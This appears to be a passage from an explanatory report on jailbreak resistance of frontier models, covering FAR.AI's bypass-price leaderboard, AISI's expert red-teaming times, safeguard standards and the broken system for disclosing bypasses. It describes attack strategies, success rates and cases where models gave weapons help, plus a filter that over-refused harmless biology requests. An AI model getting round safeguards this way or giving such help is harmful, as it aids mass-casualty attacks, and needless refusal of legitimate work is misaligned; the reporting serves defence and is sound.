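Some models answered a few plainly worded technical requests without any bypass. Grok 4.5 answered 15 of the 180 technical requests at least once in ten tries, including four about explosives. Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol each answered one, and Fable answered none. No model answered any of the openly malicious requests.

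### What the price leaves out

FAR.AI tested only fixed attacks, which don't change in response to what the model writes. Attacks that adapt work better against strong safeguards, but running them at this scale would have cost too much. The automated technique that AISI announced in February shows how much this omission could matter. GAO's investigators also succeeded only after they stopped using prewritten prompts.

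Skill also lowers the price. About 6% of the random combinations were universal on Grok, compared with 77% of the expert's choices, so someone with the same judgement would need fewer than two tries on average. But the estimate assumes that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, which a beginner would have to build or do without. It also ignores bans, although an attacker who sends thousands of harmful requests is likely to lose some accounts. FAR.AI says the figures are useful for comparing models but are not absolute prices.

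Once somebody shares a technique, the price of finding it hardly matters. If finding a bypass costs F, n people use it and each use costs u, then

cost per person = F / n + u.

If 1,000 people split the $14,000 cost of finding a bypass and each spent $1 to use it, each would pay $15. The public attack on DeepSeek-V4-Pro was cheap for this reason. A developer can raise the price again by blocking the technique, but the BBC's retest suggests the increase may be temporary.

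An attacker also has to act on the answer. Buying materials, learning to handle them and avoiding the police may take far more money and effort than the bypass, especially for a biological weapon. A simple explosive takes much less of both, so the safeguard may be a larger part of the total obstacle.

FAR.AI did not check whether the answers were accurate. Earlier research found that bypasses often make a model's answers worse, but this protection is weakening. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 bypasses on Claude models in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*. The small Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its performance on five tests, while Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting lost 7.7%. AISI's automated technique caused almost no loss. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, recommend that developers stop relying on such losses when they argue that a model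 is safe.

The leaderboard doesn't penalize a model for refusing harmless requests. FAR.AI tested Fable 5 in mid-July, when Anthropic's original biology filter was still in place. A high bypass price is less impressive when it comes from a filter that also blocks biologists' harmless requests.

Finally, an attacker can choose the weakest model that is good enough for the job. If several models can all help, the price that matters is

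min(c₁, c₂, …, cₙ),

where each c is the cost of bypassing one of them. Making Fable ten times as expensive to break would not change this minimum while Grok costs $58. It would still protect anything that only Fable can do. AISI makes a similar case for strong safeguards on the most capable models, since they can buy time for governments and defenders to prepare before weaker or unprotected models catch up.

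### How long government experts needed

AISI measures the same obstacle in hours of expert work. In its comparison of two systems from December 2025, testers needed only 10 minutes to bypass the earlier one because they could use a publicly known weakness. They needed more than seven hours for the later one because they had to invent a new attack. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer.

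These two times come from biology, one of the best-defended subjects, and AISI found much less progress elsewhere. It also found almost no relationship between a model's capability and its resistance to attacks. In data from a public contest, capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. AISI attributes most of the improvement to companies' work on their defences, so a developer can't expect its next model to be safer just because it is more capable.

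The most recent published time is for cybersecurity. The Decoder reports that AISI needed six hours to develop a universal bypass of GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked.

FAR.AI also tested GPT-5.5, in late June, and found no universal bypass. Its result may differ from AISI's partly because of OpenAI's updates and partly because of the method. At an assumed wage of $200 an hour, AISI's six hours would cost $1,200, much less than the $14,000 implied by FAR.AI's random search. A skilled person who adapts their attempts can evidently cost much less than a large random search, although few people have the skills of AISI's testers.

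There is no comparable time for the newest models. In September, Kelly reported that OpenAI, like Anthropic, might stop giving AISI its new models. AISI later tested GPT-6.2 Astra, but it switched off the cyber safeguards to measure the model's hacking ability, according to its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

FAR.AI plans to add new models to the leaderboard as companies release them. *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from Gray Swan, a company that runs red-teaming contests, already gives success rates for some of these models. A single attempt to get help with chemical weapons succeeded 1.4% of the time on GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% of the time on Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need an average of about 71 tries to succeed on Astra and 18 on Neon. These rates can't be converted into leaderboard prices, because one success is not a universal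 bypass.

### A minimum standard

FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards along with the leaderboard. It requires that no known or easily discovered version of the listed attacks can reliably get a model to give usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. Developers may choose how to meet the standard.

FAR.AI recommends defences that leading companies have already described in public. Developers can monitor the model's written reasoning, which may show a plan to comply before the answer appears. They can also read its internal activity with probes like Anthropic's, run independent filters on requests and answers, and train the model to put the developer's instructions above the user's. FAR.AI adds that developers should test attacks in combination, since a model that resists two techniques separately may fail when an attacker combines them.

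Anthropic has used classifiers of this kind since May 2025, and OpenAI introduced its layered safeguards that July. FAR.AI attributes the strong results of Fable and GPT-5.6 Sol to more than a year of work on such systems. The standard is realistic, since two companies have shown that the listed attacks can be stopped, but it is also low. FAR.AI says that passing does not make a model secure, and that a model that fails is open to techniques competitors already block.

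A developer could train a model against only the attacks on a published list. The huge number of combinations makes this harder, and FAR.AI intends to revise the list. FAR.AI suggests that governments adopt the standard for their own purchases. A government that does so should also use some unpublished attacks, and it should limit refusals of harmless questions so that a company can't pass by blocking chemistry altogether.

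### Why reporting a bypass is difficult

FAR.AI gave the companies an unredacted copy of its findings before publishing. Researchers without its contacts have fewer options. Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, and Rich Barton-Cooper of the research programme MATS argued in August that the whole system for disclosing bypasses is broken.

FAR.AI found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with any formal way to report a bypass. Both companies pay bounties for CBRN bypasses, but researchers must first be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude bypasses from their programmes for reporting security flaws.

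Google considers such programmes the wrong solution, because fixing a bypass takes long-term work across several disciplines. It relies on the feedback buttons in its products. Gleave and Barton-Cooper tried the buttons and found no way to describe a technique and no confirmation that anyone had received the report. They also dispute Google's reason, since some methods let developers block a whole class of bypasses after seeing a few examples.

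SpaceXAI takes reports by email. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed the company about a universal bypass and included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automatic reply.

Looking for harmful answers also breaks the developers' usage policies, and the promises that protect security researchers from legal action may not cover bypasses. Participants in Anthropic's CBRN programme need permission to disclose a bypass, even after the company has fixed it. OpenAI's agreement restricts disclosure of all prompts, answers and findings. If a technique also works on a competitor's model, the researcher may not be free to warn that competitor.

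Some secrecy is necessary, because a working bypass is dangerous until the developer has fixed it. Gleave and Barton-Cooper accept this but want narrower restrictions that expire. Katie Moussouris, who reviewed Amazon's report on Fable, also objects to NDAs in bounty programmes and asks why anyone would sign one just to tell a company about its own flaws.

Disputes over severity add to the problem. Developers grade the reports themselves, usually by unpublished criteria, and a serious grade can embarrass them. Gleave says companies listen to FAR.AI but dispute the severity of its findings and decide alone when to fix them. FAR.AI has a stake in this argument because it tests models for developers before release. Still, that testing can succeed. In *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, FAR.AI reports bypassing all the real-time safeguards on an OpenAI model before launch, in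 time for OpenAI to fix the flaw.

Anthropic's newer programme for cyber bypasses of Fable 5 is much more open than the CBRN programme. Anyone can submit a report without signing an NDA, publish the finding after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, and tell other affected companies, but the programme doesn't pay. Anthropic set it up after the recall, and Gleave and Barton-Cooper suspect that it is more open because of government pressure. Another explanation is that details of a chemical or biological bypass are more dangerous to release, although that would not justify silence about a flaw the company has already fixed.

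The two authors want every developer to accept reports all year, publish its grading criteria and allow researchers to inform governments and other companies. The draft severity scale Anthropic published after the recall is a start, but it covers only cyberattacks. In the longer term, they propose an independent clearinghouse that would grade reports, notify every affected company at once and publish how long each took to fix the problem.

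The clearinghouse would be modelled on the CERT Coordination Center, which has handled reports of software flaws since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a free tool that sends reports about AI systems to that centre. Software is easier to repair than a language model, because a security update usually removes the flaw it targets, while a model that refuses one version of an attack may still comply with another. The clearinghouse would therefore have to test variations of each technique before it recorded a bypass as fixed.
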